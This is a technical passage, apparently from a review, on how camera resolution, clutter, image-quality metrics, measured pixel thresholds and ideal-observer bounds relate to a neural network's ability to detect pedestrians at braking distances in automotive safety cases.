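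The model's probabilities also leave out some of the observers' mistakes. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found that even well-trained groups levelled off at about 90% correct on clear images at close range, and they could not link the remaining errors to image quality, training or apparent motivation. The model excludes these errors, along with lucky guesses, because it is meant for comparing cameras. Its curve therefore rises toward 100% where observers levelled off at about 90%, so a safety case would have to add the errors back in.

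### The image interpretability scale

Analysts of satellite and aerial images rate the whole image instead of a particular target. The National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) runs from 0 (uninterpretable) to 9, based on the tasks an analyst could perform with the image. Each level roughly corresponds to the ground width of the finest line pair in the image. At 69 m our thermal camera records line pairs 17 cm wide, which would correspond to level 8. Engineers can predict the rating from a camera's resolution and other physical properties, and Leachtenauer cites work that relates ratings to Johnson's thresholds. But a rating doesn't give the probability that anyone will find a pedestrian, so it adds little to a car's safety case.

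### Clutter and lookalikes

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs show two thermal images of the same hot vehicle in the same place, with the same contrast against its immediate background. The vehicle is obvious in one image and hard to find in the other, where the objects around it have become much hotter. They estimate that clutter of this kind can change the range by a factor of four, and few features of a sensor's design can change it as much.

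In the early 1980s David Schmieder and Marshall Weathersby found a way to measure clutter. They divided a scene into square cells about twice as high as the target, averaged the cells' brightness variances and took the square root. Dividing the target's signal by this number gives a signal-to-clutter ratio. They then tested how many line pairs observers needed at different ratios, and Donohue reproduces the results. The distances in brackets again assume our camera and a person 0.5 m wide.

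| Chance of detection | Low clutter (ratio above 10) | Moderate clutter (1 to 10) | High clutter (below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 line pairs (412 m) | 1.0 (206 m) | 2.5 (82 m) |
| 90% | 0.9 (229 m) | 1.7 (121 m) | 7.0, estimated (29 m) |

Johnson's detection threshold of one line pair corresponds to moderate clutter. In high clutter, the 90% range is less than half of the 69 m the car needs. A street full of warm engines, lamps and sunlit walls may well be closer to high clutter than to an open field, so an engineer can conclude very little from a detection range without a description of the background.

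Recognition and identification depend on what else the target could be. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs write that nobody can say how far away a sensor can identify a Russian T72 tank without knowing the alternatives. Telling it from an American M60 is fairly easy, but telling it from an older Russian T62 is much harder. When they removed three vehicles from their set of 12, including two that resembled the T72, the threshold V₅₀ dropped from 23.3 to 20.0 cycles, even though the remaining nine looked the same as before. A pedestrian could be confused with bollards, tree trunks and posters of people, none of which were in the Army's tests.

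Leachtenauer traced the same effect to individual features. In his unpublished test with eye-chart letters, observers made 9 errors on L and 106 on N. They confused F with P 60 times but never with L. He suggests that people identify an object when they can resolve the features that distinguish it from the alternatives, and that the size of these features need not be related to the size of the object.

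Military vehicles followed this pattern. Leachtenauer reanalyzed two studies in which trained observers identified 12 vehicles in blurred images. The Army's threshold for a 50% success rate was 6 cycles, but the ten observers in the first study needed 8.9 with infrared images, and the nine in the second needed 11.5 with infrared and 7.5 with visible light. Needing 11.5 cycles instead of 6 cuts the range almost in half. The second study removed some of the vehicles' more obvious distinguishing features, which may explain part of the shortfall. Results differed even more between vehicles. In visible light, observers needed about 18 cycles to identify the T55 tank half of the time, but they identified two other vehicles well over half of the time at 6.7 cycles.

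### Agreement with field tests

The Army's models have a better record when they predict averages. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) reports that the early thermal model predicted the range for a given probability in the field to within 20%. But Donohue thought Johnson's criteria were highly unlikely to meet an Air Force requirement for the same accuracy without major changes, because of the effects of clutter, target type, training and time pressure.

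Both assessments can be right. Ratches and colleagues explain that the model predicts the average for a group of observers looking at many types of target, not the chance of identifying a specific vehicle. They also say that choosing the threshold for a situation often took an expert, so some of the accuracy may be due to the experts. An Air Force pilot looking for one kind of target on one evening, or a driver looking for one pedestrian, may do much better or worse than the average.

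The widest collection of results is in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a Sandia National Laboratories review of nearly 100 documents. It concludes that the original criteria no longer reflect current research or technology. It cites a 1998 Army report that compared detection thresholds across many tests. The number of cycles needed for a 50% chance of detection ranged from 0.75 to 4.1 in 24 infrared tests, with an average of 1.8, and from 0.72 to 11.7 in eight visible-light tests. Predicted range is inversely proportional to the threshold, so the infrared results alone allow more than a fivefold difference in range. Much of the spread comes from differences in clutter, time limits, targets and observers, so a single threshold can cover only a narrow range of conditions.

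False alarms make the thresholds even harder to compare. Ratches and colleagues say that the observers tested to produce the Army's probability curves responded only when they were very confident, which kept false alarms extremely rare. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe searches in which soldiers zoomed in on anything suspicious, typically three times before they found a target. These searches gave low detection thresholds and many false alarms. An engineer who uses a detection threshold therefore has to find out the same observers' false alarm rate. The UL 4600 standard calls for carmakers to provide both numbers for the same reason.

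### Differences between observers

Individual observers also differ widely from the average. In the studies that Leachtenauer reanalyzed, the share of correct answers varied by 25 percentage points among trained observers. Donohue cites a 1969 review by Herschel Self, which reported that some people consistently found targets two to three times as fast as others across dozens of scenes. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, an Army analysis found that real observers' scores varied much more than those of simulated observers of equal skill, whose scores differed only by chance.

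Training accounts for part of this. In the *Target Identification Predictor Study*, scores from classroom training and from a test of finding simple shapes hidden in complex ones together predicted 33% of the variation in identification skill among 208 junior soldiers. Experience may also change how readily people respond. A 1995 study that Sjaardema and colleagues summarize found that soldiers reacted more quickly to a possible target, while civilians tended to wait until they were certain.

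Sjaardema and colleagues conclude that nobody has fully modeled the differences between observers or run the experiments needed to do so. This limits the use of the criteria even for human drivers. If a group of ten drivers detects pedestrians 90% of the time at some distance, each driver might miss one pedestrian in ten, or one driver might miss them all while the other nine miss none.

Many of the thresholds also assume that observers have unlimited time to search. In a 1978 Army search model, the average time to find a target is 6.8 seconds divided by N/N₅₀. At twice the detection threshold this is 3.4 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 94 m. The formula describes soldiers searching for military targets, so it may overestimate the time a driver watching the road ahead needs. Still, it shows that a person can have enough resolution to detect something and find it too late.

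### Applying human thresholds to a machine

None of these criteria sets an upper limit on what software can detect. The contrast threshold function includes the limits of human eyesight and of the display, but a neural network reads the pixel values directly. It can also process the whole image at once instead of searching it piece by piece. Human observers did better than Johnson's average when the background was plain, and half a line pair was then enough for a 50% chance of detection. An engineer who argues that a camera cannot reveal a person beyond 206 m, because the person then spans less than one line pair, is relying on a limit that human observers have exceeded. The criteria do not set a lower limit either, because the observers were trained and knew what they were looking for, and a network may fail on images they found easy.

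Wang and Zhang (2002), in *Infrared imaging system performance model based on machine vision*, argued that Johnson's criteria do not suit infrared cameras whose images go to software, and proposed a model without the human observer. It compares the target's signal with the combined interference from clutter and noise after processing. For a given detection algorithm and threshold, it calculates the detection range and the probabilities of detection and false alarm. These are closer to the quantities a safety case needs. But the results apply only to the chosen algorithm, and calculating them requires knowing how that algorithm responds to clutter, which is difficult to determine for a neural network.

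Engineers can still use the human criteria early in a design to compare lenses and sensors. The TTP metric can refine the comparison when the candidates differ in noise or contrast, but it weights contrast according to human vision, which may not suit a neural network. The safety case should use these results to justify the choice of camera, but take detection probabilities from tests of the software that will run in the car.

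## How well physical measures predict neural network detection

Testing the finished software with every candidate lens and sensor would be slow and expensive, so camera makers would rather predict what a neural network will detect from measurements made by photographing a chart in a laboratory. Several of the measures they have tried are useful for ranking cameras, but none predicts a detection rate accurately enough to replace testing the software.

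### Contrast measures for car cameras

In 2016 the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, approved a project to standardize how the car industry measures image quality. At first, the project's most important measure was contrast detection probability (CDP), according to *Contrast detection probability* (Artmann, Geese and Gäde, 2019).

To measure CDP, a tester photographs two gray patches of known contrast C. Software then takes one pixel from each patch and computes their contrast as (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are the pixel values. Noise gives every pair of pixels a slightly different result. CDP is the probability that the measured contrast C_m comes close enough to the true one:

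CDP = P[(1 − δ)·C ≤ C_m ≤ (1 + δ)·C],

with a tolerance δ of, for example, 10%. The contrast signal-to-noise ratio (CSNR) uses the same pairs of pixels, but divides their average contrast by its standard deviation.

Suppose the color camera from the earlier calculations photographs a coat that differs from its background by 20%. On an overcast day, CDP is 87% and CSNR is 15. At night, with headlights lighting the coat at 69 m, CDP falls to 9% and CSNR to 1.

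CDP cannot exceed 100%, so it barely distinguishes between good cameras. CSNR has no maximum, but it is undefined for a fully black patch next to a fully white one, which any software could tell apart. Neither measure accounts for blur or the object's size.

The detectability index, d′, does include size. Engineers in medical imaging and defense use it to express how far apart the "object present" and "object absent" signals are, in units of their noise. If an object covers n pixels with independent noise and the same signal-to-noise ratio in each,

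d′ = √n × signal-to-noise ratio per pixel.

At 69 m, a pedestrian covers about 390 pixels in the color camera's image. With a ratio of 1.4 in the headlights, d′ is 28. At that value, software that knew the pedestrian's exact shape and position and the background in advance would almost never make a mistake, even though the same image's CDP of 9% suggests that detection is hopeless.

*Comparison of Detectability Index and Contrast Detection Probability* (Jenkin, 2019) compared d′ and CDP with the performance of a matched filter, which searches an image for a known shape. CDP gave a rough ranking of cameras under certain constraints. It failed to track the filter's performance for targets darker than their background and responded only weakly to changes in the camera. These are good reasons to prefer d′, but a matched filter is the kind of detector that d′ describes, so the comparison does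 not show that d′ predicts what a neural network will detect.

The finished standard, IEEE 2020-2024, came out in March 2025. It replaces CDP with contrast transfer accuracy (CTA), which measures how accurately a camera reproduces the contrast in a scene. Image Engineering's *IEEE-2020 Standard Testing* lists CSNR, resolution, noise, dynamic range and flare among the other measures. The IEEE Standards Association says the standard is meant to make measurements consistent and give the industry common reference points. A carmaker can therefore use it to compare two suppliers' cameras, but a good result does not establish any detection rate. IEEE (2025) lists a revision as a current project.

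CTA can miss differences that affect detection. In *ISP Tuning for Improved Image Quality in Machine Vision*, Geever, Brophy and colleagues (2024) changed the processing inside a camera and measured both CTA, as the draft standard defined it, and object detection. Adding noise and sharpening edges produced similar CTA scores but different detection scores. They found MTF50, the level of detail at which the camera keeps half of the contrast, to be a better guide to detection, although detection improved with it only for some networks.

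The contrast measures did better in a test by the camera-testing company DXOMARK. In *Evaluation of image quality metrics designed for DRI tasks with automotive cameras*, Klein, Eleftheriou and colleagues (2023) simulated about 7,000 images of license plates with different brightness, contrast and noise, and gave them to a neural network that reads plates. For large and medium-sized characters, the correlation between CDP and the share of plates read correctly was above 0.8. CSNR did as well once Klein and colleagues applied a cutoff of 15, but they found no easy way to choose it. The correlations were lower for small characters in noisy images.

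A correlation of 0.8 accounts for 64% of the variation in the results, which is useful for comparing cameras. But the measures predicted results worst for small, noisy characters, and a distant pedestrian at night is also small and noisy in a camera image.

Klein and colleagues also tried a chart with patterns of many sizes and recorded the finest pattern the camera reproduced correctly at least half the time. The finest characters the network could read were two to four times as coarse as that pattern. An engineer who used the chart to predict reading distance could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

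### Simulated cameras and windscreens, 2019 to 2023

Liu, Lian and colleagues at Stanford University (2019) took a more direct approach in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, simulating the whole camera and training networks on its images. They generated about 5,000 city scenes and calculated how light from each would pass through a 6 mm lens onto sensors with different pixel sizes. The sensors all had the same area, so those with smaller pixels had more of them. For each pixel size, they trained a network from scratch on 3,000 images and tested it on 750 others.

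Each reported distance is the one at which average precision fell to 0.5. Average precision combines missed cars and false detections in one score, so 0.5 does not mean the network found half of the cars. The last column of the table gives the apparent height of a 1.5 m tall car at each distance.

| Pixel size | Distance at which average precision is 0.5 | Height of a car at that distance |
|---|---|---|
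| 6 µm | 55 m | 27 pixels |
| 3 µm | 98 m | 31 pixels |
| 1.5 µm | 110 to 115 m | 52 to 55 pixels |

Cutting the pixel size to a quarter only doubled the range at which the network detected cars. The range would have quadrupled if the network needed a fixed number of pixels, but with the smallest pixels it needed cars to be about twice as many pixels tall. Smaller pixels each collect less light, distant cars are more often partly hidden, and few of the cars in the training images were that far away. Liu and colleagues did not separate these effects, but their result rules out a single pixel threshold even for one network design and one type of object.

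The benefit of smaller pixels also seems to depend heavily on training. An earlier paper by the same group, *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2019), compared 6 µm and 3 µm pixels using a network trained mainly on real photographs from other cameras. The two sensors performed equally well up to about 40 m, and beyond that the smaller pixels gained only about 5 m. The gain was 43 m in the experiment where each sensor had its own network. The two experiments also used different networks and scenes, so training may not explain the whole difference.

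Exposure could matter as much as pixel size. In dim scenes, the best exposure gave a range of about 130 m with 3 µm pixels, and a poor exposure cut it to 35 m or less. Some failures were too rare to affect the average. In one scene, a shiny white car in the middle of the image caused the camera to set a very short exposure, and the network then missed a red car in the shade.

By day, processing that would ruin a photograph for a human viewer made almost no difference to the network's performance, which was equally good on raw sensor data, ordinary color images and images with extreme brightness adjustments. Bergstrom and Messinger (2024), in *Image quality and object detection performance*, likewise write that people's judgments of image quality may differ from measures based on software performance.

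The windscreen in front of a camera raises the same problem. For the 2023 paper *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, Volkswagen researchers and their colleagues simulated windscreens with random amounts of defocus and astigmatism. They applied each windscreen's blur to a batch of road images and ran two networks on them. One assigned every pixel to a class such as road or car, and the other also detected vehicles, traffic lights and signs.

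Windscreens with the same MTF at half the Nyquist limit, the value suppliers had begun to specify, could still produce clearly different network performance. Like the single number in Johnson's method, this value does not measure how clearly the camera shows details of other sizes.

Two measures that cover the whole range of detail tracked the networks' scores better, and both did so consistently. The Strehl ratio divides the area under the camera's MTF curve by the area for a perfect lens. The optical informative gain does the same with the squared MTF, which gives more weight to details that keep high contrast. To set a pass mark, a carmaker would need each value to correspond to only one level of performance, and the researchers left that question to future work. They also simulated only the simplest kinds of blur.

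In their results, blur reduced both the accuracy and the confidence of the pixel-labeling network, but accuracy fell faster. The typical gap between the two was 15.6% with perfect optics and grew as the blur increased. A car therefore could not rely on this network's confidence to detect that a replacement windscreen was degrading its camera's image.

These experiments are mainly of historical interest, because the networks they tested are several generations old and the measured distances do not apply to any current car. Researchers have since looked for a better measure of the camera and begun to measure the limits of newer detectors directly.

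### Information capacity as a predictor

Blur and noise both remove information from an image, so a measure that combines them should predict detection better than either alone. Shannon information capacity combines them by adding up log₂(1 + signal power/noise power) over all levels of detail, giving a result in bits per pixel.

Geever, Brophy and colleagues (2026), in *Information Capacity as a Predictor of Perception Performance*, tested whether information capacity predicts how well neural networks detect objects. They degraded a simulated chart of people and cars by varying its blur and contrast, then ran several detection networks on the images. According to Imatest's *Validating Information Metrics Correlation with Object Detection*, the chart showed people in four sizes, and the researchers also varied the noise.

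For one network, information capacity shared 1.66 bits of information with detection accuracy, while MTF50 shared only 0.49. Knowing the information capacity was roughly as useful as sorting the images reliably into three levels of accuracy, and knowing MTF50 was less useful than sorting them into two. For all the networks, accuracy stayed nearly constant above an information capacity of 0.25 bits per pixel.

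This is the most promising camera measure so far. An engineer could use it to find conditions, such as dusk or light fog, in which a camera's images drop below the level where accuracy begins to fall. But the 0.25 figure comes from a simulated chart, which lacks the clutter of a real street, and Geever and colleagues call the study preliminary. One of them works for Imatest, which sells image-testing software. The result would be hard to check on existing road images because, according to *Measuring Natural Scenes SFR of Automotive Fisheye Cameras* (2024), even the camera's MTF is unknown for many public driving datasets.

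### Pixel thresholds measured on recent detectors

Other researchers have measured directly how large an object must be in the image. Chauhan, Jain and colleagues (2026) needed such a threshold in *HEROIC* for a flying robot and a walking robot that search together for people in simulated disaster scenes. Their detector looks for any object the user describes in words and reports dozens of false targets per mission, so a second network tries to filter them out.

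Chauhan and colleagues compared 64,000 simulated detections with the true positions of the objects. For objects less than 20 pixels tall, the filter's score was 0.51, where 0.5 is pure chance. By 30 pixels the filter was reliable. They therefore set the maximum range at

R = f·h/30,

where f is the focal length in pixels and h is the visible height of the object. Their camera has a wide view and a focal length of only 244 pixels, so the range is 13.8 m for a standing person and 4.2 m for a person who is 70% hidden by rubble. The flying robot cannot safely go below 6 m, so in the second case it stops searching and helps the walking robot find a way in. Without this change of role, the share of successful missions in a simulated collapsed house fell from 82% to 68%. Even a rough threshold is good enough for a decision of this kind.

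With the 824-pixel focal length of our thermal camera, the formula gives a range of 48 m for an adult. A car with that range could drive at 82 km/h if it braked hard. A safety case could not use the 48 m figure, because the 30-pixel threshold describes how well a filter separates true detections from false ones, not the probability of missing a person. The same project's detector model gives only a 60% chance of finding a target, even at close range. The images were also simulated, and none came from a thermal camera.

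Lenhard, Kels and Koch of the German Aerospace Center trained seven versions of the widely used YOLO detector on the same 124,000 real thermal images of small drones (*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, 2026). The version with the lowest miss rate missed 41.9% of the drones, and 37% of its reports were false. A larger version missed 53.7%, but only 3% of its reports were false. The table shows the larger version's miss rate by drone size.

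| Size of the drone in the image | Drones missed |
|---|---|
| Less than 8 × 8 pixels | 70.5% |
| 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 pixels | 45.2% |
| 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 pixels | 34.3% |
| 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels | 69.0% |

Physics can help explain why the detector missed the smallest drones, but not why it missed so many of the largest. Lenhard and colleagues attribute the misses among the largest drones to training, because at most 1% of the drones in the dataset were that large. An engineer who assumed that detection always improves as an object gets closer would not have predicted these misses.

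Training data mattered more than the choice of network. Across the seven versions trained on the same images, average precision ranged from 0.65 to 0.76. Training one version separately on each of five image sets gave scores from 0.13 to 0.75 on the same test.

The miss rate varied with background and temperature as well as size. The detector missed 12% of drones over water but 68% in front of urban backgrounds. The miss rate rose from 38% to 65% when drones were nearly the same temperature as their surroundings. Background, size and temperature did not vary independently in the dataset, so these figures do not isolate the effect of each one.

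Two thermal cameras filmed the same flights, which allowed a fairly direct comparison of the sensors. On the less sharp camera's images, a network trained on the sharper camera did almost as well as one trained on the less sharp camera, scoring 0.61 against 0.63. On the sharper camera's images, a network trained on that camera scored 0.69, while one trained on the less sharp camera scored 0.46. In one recording, the camera abruptly changed the contrast of the whole image, and the detector lost a drone that was still visible. A calculation based on pixels and thermal noise would not have predicted that failure.

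### Detail lost between the sensor and the network

A pixel count describes what the sensor records, but software often shrinks the image before the network processes it. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) measured the resulting loss of detail for vision-language models, which answer written requests about images, in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*. These models divide an image into small squares called tokens and accept only a limited number of them, so software shrinks any image that exceeds the limit.

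In one example, an architectural drawing is 11,236 pixels wide, with symbols 74 pixels across. After the drawing is shrunk, each symbol is 13 pixels across and spans 0.4 of a token. The original file contains ample detail, but the model never receives it. Enlarging the shrunken image cannot restore that detail, but giving the model a crop of the original can.

Shi and colleagues sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models. The share of objects found rose gradually with the number of tokens per object, without a sharp threshold. The size at which each model found half of the objects ranged from less than 0.3 to 1.28 tokens across. Google's Gemini 3.8 needed 0.76 tokens to reach 90% on both the share of objects found and the share of reports that were correct. Its successor, Gemini 4, needed only 0.29, although it received the same number of tokens per image.

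Splitting architectural drawings into overlapping pieces, so that each object spanned at least 1.5 tokens, raised the share of objects that Gemini 3.8 found from 62% to 90%. The original files were the same in both cases, so the recorded images did not limit detection to 62%.

Size in tokens did not explain every miss. One model found all the objects when an image contained two, but only 22% when it contained 96 of the same size. More detail could also make results worse. On large drawings, GPT-5.6's score, which combines misses and false reports, dropped from 0.89 to 0.33 in a high-resolution mode. Shi and colleagues found this effect only when they sent OpenAI models images larger than the standard input.

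The detectors in cars differ from these models, but shrinking an image has the same effect on both. If software reduces an image from 3,840 to 640 pixels wide, a pedestrian 60 pixels tall becomes 10 pixels tall. A safety case should therefore state an object's size at the network's input as well as on the sensor. If the two differ, the developer may be able to extend the detection range without changing the camera, by processing a full-resolution crop of the road ahead.

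### Measuring a threshold for one's own detector

A developer can measure how detection depends on size for the network and camera that will go into the car. The developer has to define what counts as a detection before testing, including the confidence setting and the number of images needed to confirm it. Testers must record false alarms at the same setting.

Testers also need to know where every pedestrian is, including those that nobody can see in the image. Staged tests with measured positions provide this information, but hand-drawn labels don't, because people tend to leave out the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues ignored cars too small for a person to recognize, which removed 24% of the cars from their data and improved the network's measured performance.

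The testers then sort the encounters by the pedestrian's height at the network's input, by contrast with the background and by how much of the body is hidden. Thirty images of the same person walking past count as one encounter. Suppose that 100 encounters in each size group, all with good contrast and an unobstructed view, give these results:

| Height at the network's input | Distance for our thermal camera | Pedestrians detected out of 100 | Detection rate, lower 95% limit |
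|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 pixels | 96 to 144 m | 60 | 51% |
| 15 to 20 pixels | 72 to 96 m | 85 | 78% |
| 20 to 30 pixels | 48 to 72 m | 97 | 92% |
| 30 to 40 pixels | 36 to 48 m | 100 | 97% |

A curve through these results makes it possible to estimate the size needed for a given detection rate. A common choice is

P(s) = P_max / (1 + (s₅₀/s)^k),

where s is the height in pixels, s₅₀ is the height at which detection reaches half of its maximum, k is the steepness and P_max is the level at which the curve flattens out. If P_max is 100%, the best fit has s₅₀ = 11.5 pixels and k = 4.5. Detection then reaches 50% at a distance of 125 m, and 99% at 32 pixels, or 45 m.

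The 99% figure is uncertain because it rests on very few misses. An analyst can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the encounters with replacement and refitting the curve each time. In this example, the 95% upper limit on the required height is around 40 pixels, which corresponds to 36 m. A car braking hard could stop within that distance from 69 km/h. Using the 50% distance of 125 m instead would suggest a speed of almost 140 km/h.

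Assuming that P_max is 100% is also risky. Trained soldiers levelled off at about 90% even on clear images, and a neural network may also level off below 100%. If P_max is 98%, no increase in size will bring the detection rate to 99%. The results in this example do not rule out a P_max of 98%, because by the 3/n rule 100 successes out of 100 are still compatible with a 3% miss rate.

The analyst should also check each size group separately before trusting the curve. The curve can only rise with size, so it would have hidden the German detector's failures on large drones. Accounting for contrast and hidden body parts requires more testing. Three levels of each and four size groups make 36 combinations, so 100 encounters per combination would total 3,600. The developer can save effort by running the most tests on the combinations that the car will meet near its stopping distance.

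### Why a borrowed threshold is unsafe

A threshold belongs to a particular network, camera, set of training images and definition of success, so using somebody else's does not replace this testing. The required size more than halved in one generation, from Gemini 3.8 to Gemini 4. Performance can also get worse when only the source of the images changes. *Neural Network Generalization* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2019) reports training the same car detector separately on 3,000 images from each of three public driving datasets. The detector trained on one of these, KITTI, did well on other KITTI images but poorly on both of the other datasets. Moving between city and highway scenes within a single dataset lowered the score by only about two points.

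Published scores may also leave out the objects that matter most. KITTI labels only objects more than 25 pixels tall. In our thermal camera, an adult is that tall at 58 m, but a car needs 69 m to stop from 100 km/h. A perfect KITTI score would therefore provide no evidence about detecting pedestrians at 69 m, even if the network performed equally well on thermal images.

If a threshold borrowed from another detector is too low, the car will drive too fast for its own detector. If it is too high, the developer may buy a longer lens and needlessly give up some of the view to the sides. The safest use of published thresholds is to plan a test. If other detectors become unreliable somewhere between 10 and 40 pixels, a developer with our camera can start by placing pedestrians between 36 and 144 m away.

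## Upper bounds that hold for any algorithm

An information bound limits the information any algorithm can extract from a recording. Better software cannot exceed this bound, though it may exceed any threshold measured on existing detectors. Engineers can calculate such bounds exactly for simple targets and backgrounds, but the ones they can calculate for a real street are often too loose to be useful.

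### Why processing cannot add information

Software learns about a street only through the sensor's recording, so it cannot separate two scenes that produce the same pixel values. The data-processing inequality is the general form of this rule. If S is the scene, X the recording and Z anything that software computes from X, then

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X).

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

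The rule also holds for a restoration network that turns a blurred figure into a sharp one, because the added detail comes from the images used to train it. The sharp face shows what people usually look like and adds no information about this particular person.

Processing can still improve detection, because real detectors do not make the best use of their data. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analyzed a program that sorts points in a 2,000-dimensional space into two overlapping classes. It estimates each class's center from training examples and assigns each new point to the nearer center. Discarding 1,000 dimensions in which the classes do not differ does not affect an ideal classifier, but it reduces the effect of errors in the estimated centers. With 10,000 training examples and weakly separated classes, their formula gives an error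 rate of 26.0% before this step and 24.5% after it, compared with 22.7% for the ideal classifier. The benefit disappears as the number of training examples grows without limit.

Processing may also help a small network and harm a large one. Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, simulated blurred and noisy brain scans, added small artificial lesions to some of them and trained networks of five sizes to detect the lesions. A separate network restored the scans, which raised a standard score of similarity to the originals from 0.43 to 0.89. In one setting, the smaller networks did better on the restored scans, but the larger ones did better on the unrestored scans. *Task-based Assessment of Deep Networks for Sinogram Denoising with A Transformer-based Observer* (2022) reports a similar loss. Two denoising networks suppressed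 noise in scan data but also removed fine details, and both a standard linear detector and a newer neural network then detected targets less well.

If denoising improves a car's detection of pedestrians, the engineer has learned that the detector was wasting information. The ceiling has not moved.

### The ideal observer

The ideal observer is the decision rule that makes the best possible use of the recorded data. For each recording x, it calculates the likelihood ratio

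Λ(x) = p(x | pedestrian) / p(x | no pedestrian).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a sensor recording if a pedestrian is there, divided by its probability if nobody is there. The ideal observer reports a pedestrian whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold.

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no rule with the same or a lower false alarm rate has a higher detection rate than one that thresholds the likelihood ratio. Every recording x that a detector treats as a pedestrian adds p(x | pedestrian) to its detection rate and p(x | no pedestrian) to its false alarm rate. The likelihood ratio is the first quantity divided by the second, so the recordings with the highest ratios add the most detection per unit of false alarm. If a detector accepts those first, until it reaches its false alarm limit, replacing accepted recordings with rejected ones cannot raise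 its detection rate without exceeding the limit.

Suppose that photon noise is the only source of uncertainty, that each pixel collects 300 photons on average from a uniform background, and that a target covering 9 pixels is 5% brighter. If the observer knows where the target would appear, the likelihood ratio depends only on the total number of photons in those 9 pixels. That total averages 2,700 without the target and 2,835 with it. Photon noise gives the total a standard deviation of about √2,700, or 52. The difference of 135 photons is 2.6 times this noise, so the detectability index d′ is about 2.6.

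If the target is present half of the time, the best threshold is about halfway between the two averages, and the ideal observer gives the right answer 90% of the time. A stricter limit on false alarms requires a higher threshold. The detection rate is then

Φ(d′ − z),

where z is the height of the threshold above the background average, in units of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

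| False alarms allowed | z | Targets detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 13% |

One false alarm in 10,000 is a lenient limit. At 30 images per second, it allows about 11 false alarms an hour, even if the software checks only one position in each image. Detecting 99% of targets at this rate requires a d′ of about 6. To reach that, the target would have to cover 49 pixels instead of 9, or each pixel would have to collect about 1,600 photons instead of 300. If the noise model is right, no neural network can do this well with the original image.

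This calculation sets a meaningful limit on detection by the color camera at night. The pedestrian at 69 m, when beyond the reach of the headlights, has a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 0.12 in each of some 390 pixels, which gives a d′ of 2.4. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, no software could find more than about 9% of such pedestrians from a single image. In the headlights, d′ is 28 and the limit is practically 100%.

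### How close neural networks come

Comparison with an ideal observer also measures how much of the available information a real detector fails to use. According to *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding*, this kind of analysis separates the limits of the sensor, in that case the eye, from inefficiency in the decisions that follow.

*A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity* (Reith and Wandell, 2019) made this comparison for ResNet-18, a common network. Reith and Wandell simulated a simple camera with about 300 photons per pixel and no noise except photon noise. For each pattern and contrast level, they trained the network on 300,000 images to detect the pattern and tested it on 5,000 others. They defined sensitivity as the inverse of the contrast needed to reach a d′ of 1.5. They also trained a simpler linear classifier for comparison.

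| Pattern | ResNet-18's sensitivity relative to the ideal | Linear classifier's |
|---|---|---|
| Gratings (smooth light and dark stripes) | 3% lower | 63% lower |
| Faces | 6% lower | about two thirds lower |
| Repetitive textures | 18% lower | 64% lower |
| Irregular textures | about two thirds lower | about two thirds lower |

A better network could hardly improve on these results for gratings and faces, but for irregular textures it could need only about a third of the contrast. However, the paper's figures for this gap range from a factor of 2.5 to 5.

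The network's design may explain the difference. Its first layer applies the same 7×7-pixel filters at every position in the image, which suits patterns with repeating local features. The ideal observer gives each pixel its own weight, and its performance does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. When Reith and Wandell scrambled the pixels of a grating, the ideal observer's sensitivity did not change, but the network's dropped to 30% of the ideal.

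The network still performed about as well as the ideal observer when the target could appear in any of 16 places, although this uncertainty roughly halved the sensitivity of both. Two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, did worse, with only about half the ideal sensitivity for faces.

These results show that a network can come close to a physical limit, but not that a car's pedestrian detector does. Each network had to find only one pattern at one contrast against a plain background, while a pedestrian detector has to find people of any shape, in any clothing, against any background. All three designs date from 2015 or earlier, so newer ones may have closed the gap for irregular textures.

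### What the ideal observer has to know

The likelihood ratio requires the probability of every possible recording, with and without the target. *Effects of target-amplitude and background-contrast uncertainty predicted by a normalized template-matching observer* gives its ideal observer advance information about how often the target appears, where it would be, and how its strength and the background's contrast vary. The observer must also estimate the background's contrast in each image. This is easy for large patches of artificial noise, but harder for natural images, where the target's own contrast affects the estimate.

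For the thermal camera, an upper bound that assumes complete knowledge is far too generous. A pedestrian at 69 m covers about 125 pixels, each with noise of about 0.07 K. An observer who knew the pedestrian's exact outline and the temperature of everything behind it could detect, 99% of the time, a temperature difference of only 0.04 K, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

Real walls and roads vary by much more than that. Suppose that patches of wall the size and shape of a person differ by about 1 K, and that average temperature is the only clue. A pedestrian 0.2 K warmer than the average patch would have a d′ of 31 if sensor noise were the only uncertainty, but the variation between patches reduces it to 0.2. If a pedestrian were present half the time, the ideal observer would be right only 54% of the time.

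An engineer can safely simplify the calculation of an upper bound on performance by giving the ideal observer knowledge that real software lacks. The bound remains valid because extra knowledge can only raise it. Overstating the noise, or leaving out information that the software does receive, lowers the calculated bound, so real software may exceed it.

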